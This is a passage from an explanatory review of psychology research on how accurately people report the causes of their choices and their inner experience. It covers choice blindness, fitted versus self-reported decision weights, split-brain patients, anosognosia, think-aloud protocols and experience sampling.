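In both experiments, people reported more swaps just after they had learned to doubt the experimenters, and the difference then faded. The third experiment used only a welcome message that presented the researchers as experienced or inexperienced. It produced a smaller difference at the first swap and no detectable difference later. Most people reported no swaps, even when the experimenters seemed incompetent.

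Doubt could have helped people notice swaps or made them readier to claim one. The unswapped trials help to separate these possibilities. In the second experiment, people wrongly claimed a swap on 2.9% of unswapped trials in the incompetent condition and 0.4% in the competent condition. The measure d′ combines correct and false claims, and is higher when people are better at telling swapped trials from unswapped ones. Pooled over all three swaps, d′ is about 1.1 in the incompetent condition and 1.2 in the competent one. On these figures, doubt made people readier to claim a swap without making them better at recognising one. The estimate is rough because the 0.4% represents a single false claim, but Marchant and colleagues also favour an explanation in which people report a mismatch only when it passes a threshold.

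### People who notice and say nothing

If people need a reason to complain, some may notice a swap and keep quiet. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's *Digest* that interviews had ruled out the possibility that participants were afraid to speak up. The interviews were fairly thorough. They moved from general questions to a full explanation of the trick, and anyone who then remembered noticing something could pick out the suspicious photographs. But the photographs were of strangers, whose faces are hard to remember.

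Grassi and colleagues looked for this covert detection in two computer experiments, reported in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). In the first, 41 people chose between colour photographs of varied scenes and objects. In the second, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as in the original study. Each experiment had 30 trials, including eight swaps, and people looked at the returned picture for five seconds before explaining their choice. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all the pairs.

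With colour photographs, people mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. They later picked out 115 of the 138 swaps (83%) that they had clearly not mentioned. On average, they each wrongly picked out fewer than one other pair. This is hard to explain unless they had noticed that something was wrong. Before the researchers revealed the changes, 30 of the 41 people described them when asked only whether anything about the experiment had seemed special.

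The evidence from faces is weaker. People mentioned 60% of the swaps at the time and later picked out 20 (29%) of the 68 they had not mentioned. Forgetting may partly explain the low percentage, since they also failed to pick out almost half of the swaps they had pointed out aloud. The 29% therefore does not show how many of the unmentioned swaps they had missed at the time.

In the first experiment, 10 people never mentioned a swap. Nine of them said afterwards that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing them anyway. Someone who knowingly makes up a reason to keep an experiment going is not confabulating. If many of Johansson's participants did the same, their explanations are better evidence about politeness than about introspection.

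These answers have a weakness too, because a person's reason for staying silent is also a stated reason, and nobody controlled its cause. After the researchers explained the trick, every participant in the first experiment claimed to have noticed it. Hindsight may have influenced some of these claims, but the participants' success with the sheet suggests that most were telling the truth.

Grassi and colleagues also measured pupils, which widen when people are surprised. They had usable recordings from 35 people in the first experiment and 21 in the second. In both, pupils were wider after swaps than after unswapped choices, even when the person said nothing about the swap. This result is consistent with covert detection but cannot establish it.

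Pupils also widen with mental effort. In 2023, Philip Pärnamets and colleagues found the same response to unreported swaps and attributed it to effort, without awareness of the swap. A person's body or preferences can respond to something without the person being aware of it. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by William Wilson in which people listened to a voice in one ear while tone sequences played in the other. The listeners later preferred those sequences, although they could not recognise them as familiar.

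The most informative pupil recordings would come from swaps that people neither mentioned at the time nor recognised later. The first experiment had only 16 such swaps, from 11 people, and their pupils were not reliably wider after these swaps than after unswapped choices. In the second experiment, pupils were reliably wider after such swaps, which could mean that people had noticed the swaps and forgotten them, or that they had never consciously noticed them. Pupil size also could not identify individual swaps with much confidence. It distinguished swapped from unswapped trials with 66% accuracy in the first experiment and 61% in the second, compared with about 50% for guessing, and it did not predict whether the person would report the swap.

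The memory sheet results are therefore better evidence of covert detection than the pupil results. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully apply to card tricks. A wrong picture on a screen may look like a computer fault, but a photograph that someone has just handed to a participant is good evidence of what the participant chose, so people shown the card trick may sensibly conclude that their own memory is at fault.

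People also seem more likely to notice a swap when they care about the choice, although the evidence is mixed. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and another in which adults noticed almost every change to their answers about their own rule-breaking. But Marchant and colleagues cite a study in which the personal relevance of the material made no difference.

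### Knowing a thought without knowing its cause

Noticing a swap in a choice blindness experiment requires people to remember what they chose, while answering Nisbett and Wilson's question in the stocking study correctly requires them to know what caused their choice. Someone may notice every swap and still not know that the right-hand end of a table attracts them. It is also possible to miss a swap after knowing what one liked about the first face and then forgetting it. The evidence of covert detection therefore makes people somewhat more credible as witnesses to their own choices, but it doesn't weaken the stocking result.

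These experiments show that people can sincerely deny an influence that changed what their group did, and can report one that had no effect. Asking people whether a display affected them is therefore a poor substitute for an experiment that moves the display. A canteen manager who relied on customers' answers might try to improve a cake's icing when its position is what affects sales.

Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and feeling, and know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. A customer may correctly report thinking "that icing looks good" just before reaching for the cake. If the display prompted the thought, the report is true but omits the cause. An observer who knew only about the display would not know what the customer had thought.

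The designs in this section rarely test reports of this kind, because the experimenter controls the display but has no independent record of the thought. Most also ask for an explanation after the choice, when the thought may be gone. Investigators have unusual control over what split-brain patients see, but these patients are few and their brains are not typical. Nisbett and Wilson say their studies cannot show that people could never describe these processes accurately. They suggest that to test this, researchers would have to interrupt people during a process, warn them to pay attention to it and coach them in how to describe it.

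## Self-reports compared with models fitted to people's choices

Nisbett and Bellows's readers each judged a single job applicant, so the experiment could show only average influences across readers. When one person makes many similar choices, a researcher can study that person individually. The researcher fits a model to the choices to estimate how much each feature of the options mattered, then asks the person how much each feature mattered and compares the answers with the model's estimates.

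Suppose the canteen offers two dishes a day and posts a score from 0 to 1 for each dish's taste, cheapness, healthiness and speed of service. The usual model multiplies each score by a *weight*, a number for how much that attribute influences the person, and adds up the results:

V(dish) = w₁ · taste + w₂ · cheapness + w₃ · healthiness + w₄ · speed.

The Boltzmann rule then gives the probability of each choice, and fitting the model means finding weights that make the person's actual choices likely.

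Say the fitted weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the person reports 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0. Researchers usually score such a report by its correlation with the fitted weights. Both sets average 0.25. Subtracting the average leaves 0.35, 0.05, −0.15 and −0.25 for the fitted weights, and 0.25, −0.05, 0.05 and −0.25 for the reported ones. The products of the matching pairs add up to 0.14, and the squares of each set add up to 0.21 and 0.13, so

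r = 0.14 / √(0.21 × 0.13) ≈ 0.85.

This is a high score, but the person reported a weight for healthiness three times the fitted one. If one dish is tastier than another by 0.4, less healthy by 0.6 and otherwise equal, the fitted weights favour it by 0.18 and the reported weights by only 0.02. With β at 10, the person will choose the tastier dish 86% of the time, but someone relying on the reported weights would predict 55%.

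A weight measures how much a factor influences a person's choices, whether or not the person approves of that influence. Researchers can therefore test what people know about these influences without first deciding which ones are mistakes.

### A hundred choices per person

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in the US. Others have since applied its design to language models. In three of the studies, each person made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. Two of these used imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. Afterwards, everyone reported how much they had cared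 about each attribute. The correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

Morris and colleagues also asked about the *choice method*, the rule people use to turn their weights into a choice. Some people add up all the weighted scores, as in the canteen model. Others take shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute they care about, or noticing which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. The shortcuts can combine, which gives six possible methods in all.

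How a person combines the attributes can change which dish they choose. Suppose dish A is tastier by 0.2, while dish B is cheaper by 0.3 and healthier by 0.7. With the fitted weights above, B wins the full weighted sum by 0.16 to 0.12. Someone who goes by taste alone chooses A. So does someone who keeps the same weights but notices only which dish is better on each attribute, because A then wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

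Participants read a description of each shortcut and rated how well it matched what they had done. The share who correctly identified their whole method was 35% and 36% for homes and 47% for films. Random guessing among the six methods would be right one time in six, but always answering "the full weighted sum" would be right about 40% of the time, because that method fitted best for 40% of people across the three studies. The reports on individual shortcuts are better evidence that people knew something about their method, since those who had used a given shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who had not. They apparently knew less about their method than about their weights.

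### Why earlier studies found less self-knowledge

The high correlations for weights surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Their average forecast for the choice method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

The low forecast for weights was in line with earlier research. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, put the usual correlation between weights measured in different ways at 0.40 to 0.70. In their own four studies, 1,605 people made 14 choices among sets of three imaginary high schools, which differed in graduation rates, test results and other attributes. The average correlation with the fitted weights was between 0.45 and 0.54 when people reported their weights as percentages, and between 0.34 and 0.40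 when they rated each attribute's importance from 1 to 9. Parents of teenagers did no better than a general sample. In 16–21% of the choices, the reported weights favoured a different school from the fitted ones. Cash and Oppenheimer concluded that parents may pick schools that don't match their priorities.

These correlations are not directly comparable with those of Morris and colleagues, who correlated the nine weights within each person. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and correlated its weights across people. Suppose three canteen users have fitted weights for taste of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, but report 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The correlation for taste across the three people is −1. Yet all three may know that taste matters most to them, followed by cheapness and healthiness, and each person's four reported weights can still correlate above 0.9 with their fitted weights. A high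 correlation across people requires participants to know how their weights differ from other people's, while the correlation within one person also rises if they know what matters to nearly everyone.

Many older studies also assumed that everyone used the full weighted sum. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that such studies compare two attempts to describe how someone decides, one by a statistician and one by the person. When the descriptions differ, either could be wrong. Suppose a canteen user always takes the tastier dish and says so. If the tastier dishes were also cheaper, a model fitted with several weights may assign some weight to price, and the researcher would then mark a true report as false.

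The statistical procedure in Cash and Oppenheimer's *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (2024) carries a similar risk, because it pulls each person's estimated weights towards the group's average. They report that about 8% of their participants put more than 70% of the weight on one attribute, but the procedure never estimated a weight above 70.2% for anyone. A person who truthfully reported 100% would have appeared wrong by about 30 points.

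Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly as their reported weights implied, to find out how well a perfectly self-aware person would score. In the school studies, these simulated people scored 0.69 to 0.79 on average. In a study of 825 people choosing homes, jobs, partners or colleges, the simulated scores were 0.59 to 0.65, and the real scores were 0.48 to 0.51. Imperfect measurement therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the apparent ignorance. Reported and fitted weights implied different choices 14–17% of the time for real people and 6–7% for simulated ones.

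Another of their studies casts doubt on treating fitted weights as people's true weights. In it, 239 people chose homes in two sessions, a day or two apart. Reported weights correlated 0.76 between the sessions, and fitted weights only 0.47. If people's true weights had stayed the same and the errors in the two measures were unrelated, reported and fitted weights could have correlated at most about √(0.76 × 0.47), or 0.60. They correlated 0.54. Cash and Oppenheimer argue that people applied their preferences inconsistently. If so, some of the instability was real, and the 0.60 ceiling is too low.

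The fitted weights predicted about 93% of the choices used to estimate them, compared with 82–83% for the reported weights. For choices in the other session, the figures were about 83% and 81%, so most of the model's advantage disappeared on new choices. Both sets of predictions used the fitted model to determine which level of each attribute a person preferred, which gave the reports some help. Even so, when a model predicts new choices barely better than the person's own report does, a disagreement between them is weak evidence that the person is wrong.

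### How easy the test was

Morris and colleagues avoided several of these problems by collecting more choices and fitting all six methods to each person. But their design made self-knowledge easier in other ways. About half the people choosing homes, and 15% of those choosing films, based their choices on a single attribute and could score a perfect 1 just by naming it. The table shows how the average correlation changed when Morris and colleagues removed the easiest cases.

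| Weights compared | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without single-attribute choosers | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Without attributes reported as nearly irrelevant | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Only each person's three most important attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

A correlation based on three attributes is very unstable, so the last row is only a rough guide. But the scores do not depend mainly on people who used one attribute, or on whether people knew which attributes they had ignored.

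Cash and Oppenheimer argue that people who have to make a hundred choices get tired and fall back on simpler rules than they would normally use. If so, the long task measures each person's weights better but also makes those weights easier to report. Morris and colleagues accept that repeated, low-stakes choices could have this effect, but reply that people with more complex rules also reported their weights well, and that repetition could just as easily make choices habitual and harder to report.

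The instructions helped too. Participants saw every attribute in a table and had to wait seven seconds before each choice. They knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it. Morris and colleagues also excluded almost a quarter of the people they recruited, including those who failed comprehension checks or gave incoherent answers about their preferences.

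Newell and Shanks recommend some of these conditions in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, the 2014 review that defended the stocking shoppers. They say that, for a fair test, researchers should ask people about information relevant to the decision, soon after they make it, and with the same cues they had when choosing. Such a test can show what people are able to know about their choices, but it will probably overestimate what they know about choosing a real home, where nobody lists the attributes for them.

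The fitted model could also be misspecified. Morris and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated choosers and identified the right shortcuts for more than 80–90% of them. But the simulated choosers all used one of the model's six methods. A real person might accept a small house only if it has a large garden, which none of the six allows. Morris and colleagues argue that such errors add noise, so people's self-reports are probably more accurate than their scores indicate.

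This argument is reasonable about which attributes influenced people, but less convincing about the steps they went through to decide. Someone might picture living in each home and pick the more pleasant picture, without weighing anything. A weighted sum could still predict their choices, and they could report the right weights because they know what they like in a home, but their report would not describe how they had decided.

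### Whether outsiders could have known

In the other two studies, Morris and colleagues tested observers as a control. Each of 421 observers watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant, clicked on the same options, and then answered the same questions about that person. Unlike the original participants, observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

The observers' reports correlated with the fitted weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the choosers. Choosers were also 24–35% more likely than observers to name the right method, though the statistical evidence for this difference is weaker. The choosers' reports were therefore more accurate than observers' guesses, which is the test Nisbett and Wilson set. Newell and Shanks cite three studies from the 1980s in which people also did better than observers.

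The choosers could have matched the observers' 0.63 without introspection. Their remaining advantage could come from other private knowledge, such as remembering from past flat-hunting that they hate traffic noise. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of this, but observers demographically similar to their chooser did no better than other observers, and people with more experience choosing homes or films did not report their weights more accurately. Neither test is strong, because people of the same age and background can have very different tastes, and someone may know their own tastes well without having rented many homes.

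A better test is to change people's preferences and see whether their reports change too. *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023) did this as part of five experiments with 2,191 people. After the experimenters shifted participants' social preferences, the participants' reports of how much they wanted various outcomes changed accordingly. The reports were also more accurate than observers' guesses. A fixed theory about oneself could not explain the change in reports, although people who realised which way the experiment was pushing them could have revised their theory.

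The same experiments found that people whose motives departed from their own standards tended to misreport how much they cared about others. The canteen user who gives healthiness a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.1 may be making a similar mistake. Choices about films and kitchens involve people's self-image less, so those results may not apply to choices that people would be embarrassed to explain.

Some participants may also have known their method because they had decided on it. A person who thinks "I'll just take the bigger one" after the first few homes can report this rule by remembering the decision, as long as they stick to it. They don't need to observe how their mind makes the later choices. An observer would have to infer the rule from the choices.

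### Differences between people

Accuracy varied widely between individuals. Some people reported their weights almost perfectly, and others did worse than chance. Morris and colleagues tested attention and reasoning, asked about experience with homes or films, and gave participants questionnaires about self-reflection and insight. None of these measures predicted accuracy after correction for the number of comparisons, so people who consider themselves insightful are not clearly better at reporting how they choose. Differences in choice method, model fit and understanding of the questions explained at most about a quarter of the variation.

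Some of the range is probably noise. Someone whose reports would correlate at 0.80 over a very large number of attributes could easily score anywhere from 0.29 to 0.96 on nine. This much noise would also make it harder to detect a real link between accuracy and questionnaire scores. Morris and colleagues did not test the same people twice, which would have shown whether some are consistently more accurate than others.

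Cash and Oppenheimer found weak evidence that people benefit from knowing their weights. They had 220 people choose among three songs from written descriptions and then listen to all three. Leaving out ties, 40% had chosen the song they later enjoyed most, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Among those who had chosen a different song, people whose reported weights were closer to their fitted ones missed out on slightly less enjoyment, but the correlation was only 0.22. Even an accurate account of what drove a choice is therefore a poor guide to whether the person will like the result.

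### Visible attributes and hidden causes

People who can accurately report how much weight they gave to each of nine attributes may still miss an influence that nobody has pointed out to them. Newell and Shanks distinguish between being unaware of a cue and being aware of it without knowing how one uses it. The stocking shoppers did not think of position as a possible influence, while Morris and colleagues' participants were shown all nine attributes and only had to say how much each had mattered.

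Morris and colleagues randomly placed the two homes on the left and right, and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. But their model had no weight for position, and they did not ask participants about it. A participant who chose the right-hand home whenever two homes seemed equally good could have reported all nine weights correctly and, if asked in the same session, wrongly denied that position had affected their choices.

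A person can also know a weight without knowing where it came from. Suppose the canteen starts printing healthiness scores in bold, and this raises a customer's weight for healthiness from 0.1 to 0.3. The customer may correctly report the new weight while insisting that the bold type made no difference. Morris and colleagues propose a similar experiment, using subtle visual cues that other researchers have found to change how people choose. If participants could report how their weights had changed, their accuracy would be less likely to come from general beliefs about people. The experimenters could also ask what caused the change. A canteen manager who only wants to predict tomorrow's orders would not need to know the cause, and could ask the customer for the new weight.

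## Case studies and reports taken in the moment

Morris and colleagues needed a hundred choices to estimate what influenced one person. With a few neurological patients, investigators can know what caused a single act, because the information that prompted it never reaches the part of the brain that controls speech. Most people have better access to their own thoughts, at least for a moment, so other researchers collect reports before those thoughts are forgotten.

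### Split-brain patients

The two hemispheres of the brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres. Surgeons occasionally cut it to control severe epilepsy, and psychologists call people who have had this operation split-brain patients. In daily life they seem much the same as before, so researchers needed special tests to find out what they had lost.

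*A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes the method Michael Gazzaniga developed in the 1960s for testing split-brain patients. The patient looks at the centre of a screen while a picture appears on one side for about a quarter of a second, too briefly for the eyes to turn towards it. A picture on either side goes to the opposite hemisphere. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech, and each hemisphere controls the fingers of the opposite hand. When a spoon appears on the left, patients typically say they saw nothing, but they can pick out a spoon with the left hand.

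In the late 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient, P.S., a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left at the same time. P.S. then chose the best match for each from a set of cards, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had received the claw and the cards, but not the snow scene. Gazzaniga, who retells the case in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998), attributes such explanations to a mechanism in the left hemisphere he calls the interpreter.

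P.S. could also read words on either side of the screen. When "stand up" appeared on the left, he stood up and explained that he had needed to stretch. Unlike in the stocking study, the experimenters knew what had caused one particular man to act. He might have pointed to the shovel by luck, but he is unlikely to have stood up by chance just as the command appeared.

### What P.S. can show about other people

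The psychologist Nick Chater, in *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, argues that people have no stable beliefs and desires to look up, and that they improvise their explanations when asked. The case of P.S. shows that a person can explain an act fluently without any information about its cause, but it doesn't show that people ignore such information when they have it.

His answer was also a sensible inference about himself from the information he had, which lacked a crucial fact. An outsider who had seen the claw, the chicken and the shovel, but not the snow, might well have given the same reason.

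P.S. was unusual even among split-brain patients. He could answer questions by arranging Scrabble letters with his left hand. When asked what job he wanted, he spelled "race car driver" but said "draftsman" aloud. Gazzaniga warned in Scientific American that his first three patients had been misleading, because most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even the simplest language. The "stand up" test therefore works with very few people. Years of epilepsy before surgery may also have changed how these patients' brains were organised.

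### How divided the patients are

*Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) gives reasons to doubt the frequent textbook description of split-brain patients as having two minds, one of which cannot speak. Wherever something appears in view, every patient tested for this can report that it appeared and where, in words or with either hand. So the patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they could not identify or name it. The early experiments did not always distinguish detecting something from identifying it.

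In split-brain patients, some information may cross between the hemispheres through deeper connections that surgeons leave intact. Patients may also learn to use cues, such as slight face or eye movements that one hemisphere produces and the other can detect. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet show whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two.

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, found the classic division in three new patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. A fourth patient, BT, kept about a centimetre of it at the back. According to Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, the surgeon had stopped early because of a congested artery. In one test, the experimenter touched a finger out of the patient's sight, and the patient indicated the matching place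 on the same hand or the other. In another, patients named objects by touch.

| Patient | Located touch, same hand | Located touch, other hand | Named object, right hand | Named object, left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT (partial cut) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| NR | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

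BT showed no division on any test. The other results are less uniform than they look, because there were so few trials. Bekir and colleagues put chance at one in five and count NR's three correct names out of five as a failure to beat it, but someone guessing would get at least three right only about 6% of the time.

TJ completed only one trial with an object in her left hand because she insisted that she felt nothing there. Yet she had located every touch on that hand when she could answer with the same hand. She also struggled to arrange coloured blocks with her right hand and said that something was wrong with her vision, but then completed five of six patterns with her left. Bekir and colleagues suggest that this may be an example of Gazzaniga's interpreter. They call it an anecdote, however, and she had attempted only two patterns with her right hand.

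Patients may also feel sure of wrong answers. *Visual integration across fixation* describes a patient, DDC, who was very poor at matching pictures on opposite sides of the screen but very confident about how well he had done.

To interpret what P.S. said about the shovel, we need to know whether information about the snow reached the areas of his brain that control speech, but not how many minds he had. If a little of it did, he may have known that something had appeared on the left, but his explanation still named the wrong cause.

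### A man who could not see that his arm was weak

Some people with brain damage are unaware that one side of their body no longer moves properly. Neurologists call this anosognosia. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) estimates that it affects 20–30% of people who have a stroke in the right hemisphere.

*Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* describes one man with right-hemisphere damage who complained of nothing and could not understand why nobody would help him get up and walk. When a doctor asked where his left hand was, he held out his right, and when asked whether he could move the left one, he grabbed it with his right hand and shook it vigorously. The researchers then stimulated his balance organs, a procedure usually done by running cold water into an ear. Afterwards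 he was fully aware of his disabilities.

Such recoveries are often brief. In a 2009 case, however, a patient became immediately and permanently aware of their paralysis after watching a video of themselves. Kim and colleagues also list a later patient who improved dramatically with video but relapsed. The speed of the 2009 recovery suggests that the video caused it. Its permanence is weaker evidence, since most patients regain awareness anyway. Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou (2014) report in *Restoring awareness* that among 58 people with right-hemisphere damage, 38% were unaware of their paralysis after three days, 18% after a week and 5% after six months.

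Patients who deny paralysis often offer explanations for not moving. One might claim to have just walked to the bathroom and to be too tired to do it again. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025) reviews several theories of this denial. Patients may lack sensation from the limb. They may no longer form the intention to move it, so they never notice that it fails to move. Damage may have cut the left hemisphere off from the right, so that the left produces explanations much as it did in P.S. Or the truth may be too painful to accept. No theory fits every patient, and several causes may operate together.

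A patient's answers also depend on the question. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Formica, De Salvo and colleagues, 2022) describes a woman with a paralysed right side who agreed that she had difficulty clapping, but said that drinking from a glass with her right hand was not very difficult. Some patients deny their paralysis but act as if they know about it, while others admit it and then try to stand up and walk. An analyst who relied only on what patients say, or only on what they do, would therefore misjudge some of them.

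### Thinking aloud

P.S. answered at once, so forgetting cannot explain his mistake. In most people, the relevant thought may have been available for a few seconds and then forgotten. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, the small store of information a person has in mind at any moment. Reports become less reliable when people have to report anything outside that store.

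Suppose someone multiplies 17 by 6 in their head and says "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two". The words are already in mind, so saying them requires no new thought. If the person pictures the calculation on a blackboard instead, they have to find words for the picture, which takes longer but should not change the order of the steps. If an experimenter asks why the person split 17 into 10 and 7, the person has to search their memory or work out an answer. Ericsson and Simon expected such questions to change how people think.

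Their account also explains why a true report can be incomplete. Most adults remember that 6 × 7 is 42, so no intermediate step passes through short-term memory for them to report. Similarly, in Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair experiment, "ocean–moon" may have made "Tide" come to mind without the students thinking of the pair. If so, students thinking aloud would have said "Tide" without mentioning the pair.

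Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested the prediction about performance in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who talked during a task with people who did it silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than those who worked silently. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

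A teacher might welcome the improvement, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants to know how people solve the task silently, because asking for an explanation has changed what they do. The equal scores with and without thinking aloud are somewhat reassuring, but they don't prove that talking left people's thoughts unchanged, since people can reach equally accurate answers by different routes. The scores also don't show how much people left out of what they said.

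To check people's reports of their mental steps, researchers need an independent record of those steps. Sackur lists several steps that people can report, including silently rehearsing something to remember it and directing attention during a visual search. In a 2015 experiment that he cites, Sébastien Marti and colleagues asked people where their eyes had moved during a search and compared the answers with eye-tracker recordings. People correctly reported some of their eye movements, missed others, and reported a few that they had never made. Marti and colleagues suggest that people reported these nonexistent movements because they had moved their attention without moving their eyes, so the reports may have been accurate about attention.

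Think-aloud studies have been slow because someone has to transcribe and classify every recording. Wurgaft and colleagues automated both steps in *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025). They recorded 640 people thinking aloud as they tried to combine four numbers to make 24, then used software to turn each transcript into a map of the combinations the person had considered. The software agreed moderately well with human coders. With samples this large, researchers can study how people differ in their search for a solution, but they may mistake a coding error for a gap in someone's thinking.

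### The beeper

Because people cannot talk through their thoughts all day, *experience sampling* prompts them at random moments in ordinary life. Most studies send short questionnaires, and because the timing is random, the answers can show how often something happens. Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert used a phone app with 2,250 adults in 2010 and found that people's minds were wandering at about 47% of the prompts.

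To get fuller descriptions, the psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed *descriptive experience sampling*, in which a person carries a beeper and notes what was in their experience at the last moment before each beep. An interviewer goes through the notes with them within about a day, asking open questions about what they were experiencing and avoiding any suggestion that it must have been a word, a picture or a feeling. The first interviews also serve as training, because beginners tend to describe what they generally think about, or why, instead of the moment before the beep.

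Using a beep to prompt people to note their experience shortens the time between the experience and the first note. They still rely partly on memory, because the beep interrupts the experience and the interview comes hours later. A person may add details in the interview that were not in the notes, and nobody can check them against the original experience.

### Can people be wrong about what they are experiencing now?

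In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that people make serious mistakes about their current experience, even when they have time to reflect on it. His doubts went further than those of Nisbett and Wilson, who trusted people to know what they are feeling.

Schwitzgebel gives examples from vision, emotion and imagery. Many people believe they see a wide area clearly at any moment, but if they look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, they cannot identify it until it is almost in front of them. In another example, Schwitzgebel's wife remarks that he seems angry about doing the dishes. He examines his feelings and sincerely finds no anger, but concludes that she is probably right, because she can judge his mood from his face better than he can by introspection. People who picture the front of their house also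 become unsure when he asks how much of the image is sharp at once.

Schwitzgebel's view has some historical support. Early psychologists disagreed about whether people can have a thought without any image or other sensation. According to Sackur, both sides relied on introspection alone, so neither could refute the other. At least one side's general claim was wrong, unless people's minds differ more than either side supposed.

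Hurlburt replies that most of these examples involve general beliefs about experience or questions that untrained people have never considered. Someone may be wrong about how clearly they usually see and still be right that they were silently saying "milk" when the beeper went off. He reports that people are often surprised by their own samples, as when someone who believed they talked to themselves constantly finds that they rarely do. Petitmengin's guided interviews, which helped people notice swapped photographs, suggest that careful questioning can improve reports.

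Training observers, as the early introspectionists also did, carries a risk. An observer may learn to notice more, or may learn to describe experience in the way the trainer expects. Open questions reduce this risk, but agreement between the observer and the trainer cannot show which has happened.

Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel tried to settle their disagreement by interviewing the same person. They gave a beeper to a young woman they call Melanie, questioned her together about what she was experiencing when it beeped, and published the interviews with their arguments in *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007). Hurlburt thought that she had described much of her experience accurately, while Schwitzgebel remained pessimistic. A larger sample would not have resolved the dispute, because neither man could measure Melanie's experience except through what she told them.

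Brain scans may provide a partial check. In 2016, Hurlburt and colleagues used the beeper with five people in a scanner. A region involved in hearing was more active when participants reported that they had been speaking silently of their own accord, and less active when they spoke silently on instruction. This suggests that the reports reflected a real difference between moments, but a scan of that region cannot show whether someone described the words or the tone of voice correctly.

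### Thoughts, feelings and causes

People need little memory or interpretation to report words that were just in their minds. Feelings are harder to report because people have to classify them, and they may not recognise irritation as anger. Reports of feelings also depend on when people make them. In a study published in 1996, Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman had 154 patients rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The patients' later judgments of the whole procedure followed the worst moment and the last few minutes, and were almost unrelated to how long it had lasted. A doctor who wanted to reduce total pain would need the ratings from each minute.

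Asking people for reasons can make their reports of feelings less useful. Timothy Wilson and colleagues had people rate how interesting they found some puzzles, then recorded how long they played with each one. The ratings matched playing time much less closely among people who had first written down why they liked or disliked the puzzles. People may choose reasons that are easy to put into words and then adjust their ratings to fit. Studies that asked people to concentrate on their feelings have found the opposite effect.

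A canteen manager could apply this by giving customers a beeper that sounds as they reach for a dish. Customers could say whether they had just been thinking about the icing, and probably whether they felt hungry, though some might mistake boredom for hunger. To study the cause, the manager could display the cake on randomly chosen days. If customers took more cake on those days and also reported thinking about the icing more often, this would suggest that the display worked by making them think about the icing, even if every customer denied that it had influenced them.

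## Surveys and trials in which people misreport or do not follow instructions

If a woman reports that she was saying "milk" to herself when a beeper sounded, nobody can check. It is easier to check how long she spent on her phone, because the phone can keep a log, or whether she voted, because American states record who cast a ballot. Comparing answers with such records shows how large people's errors are, but usually not why they made them. The reason matters because statisticians correct for forgetting, lying and carelessness in different ways. This section covers people who don't do what a study asks of them, which is different from violating a model's axioms or behaving differently than forecast.

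### Reported and recorded behaviour

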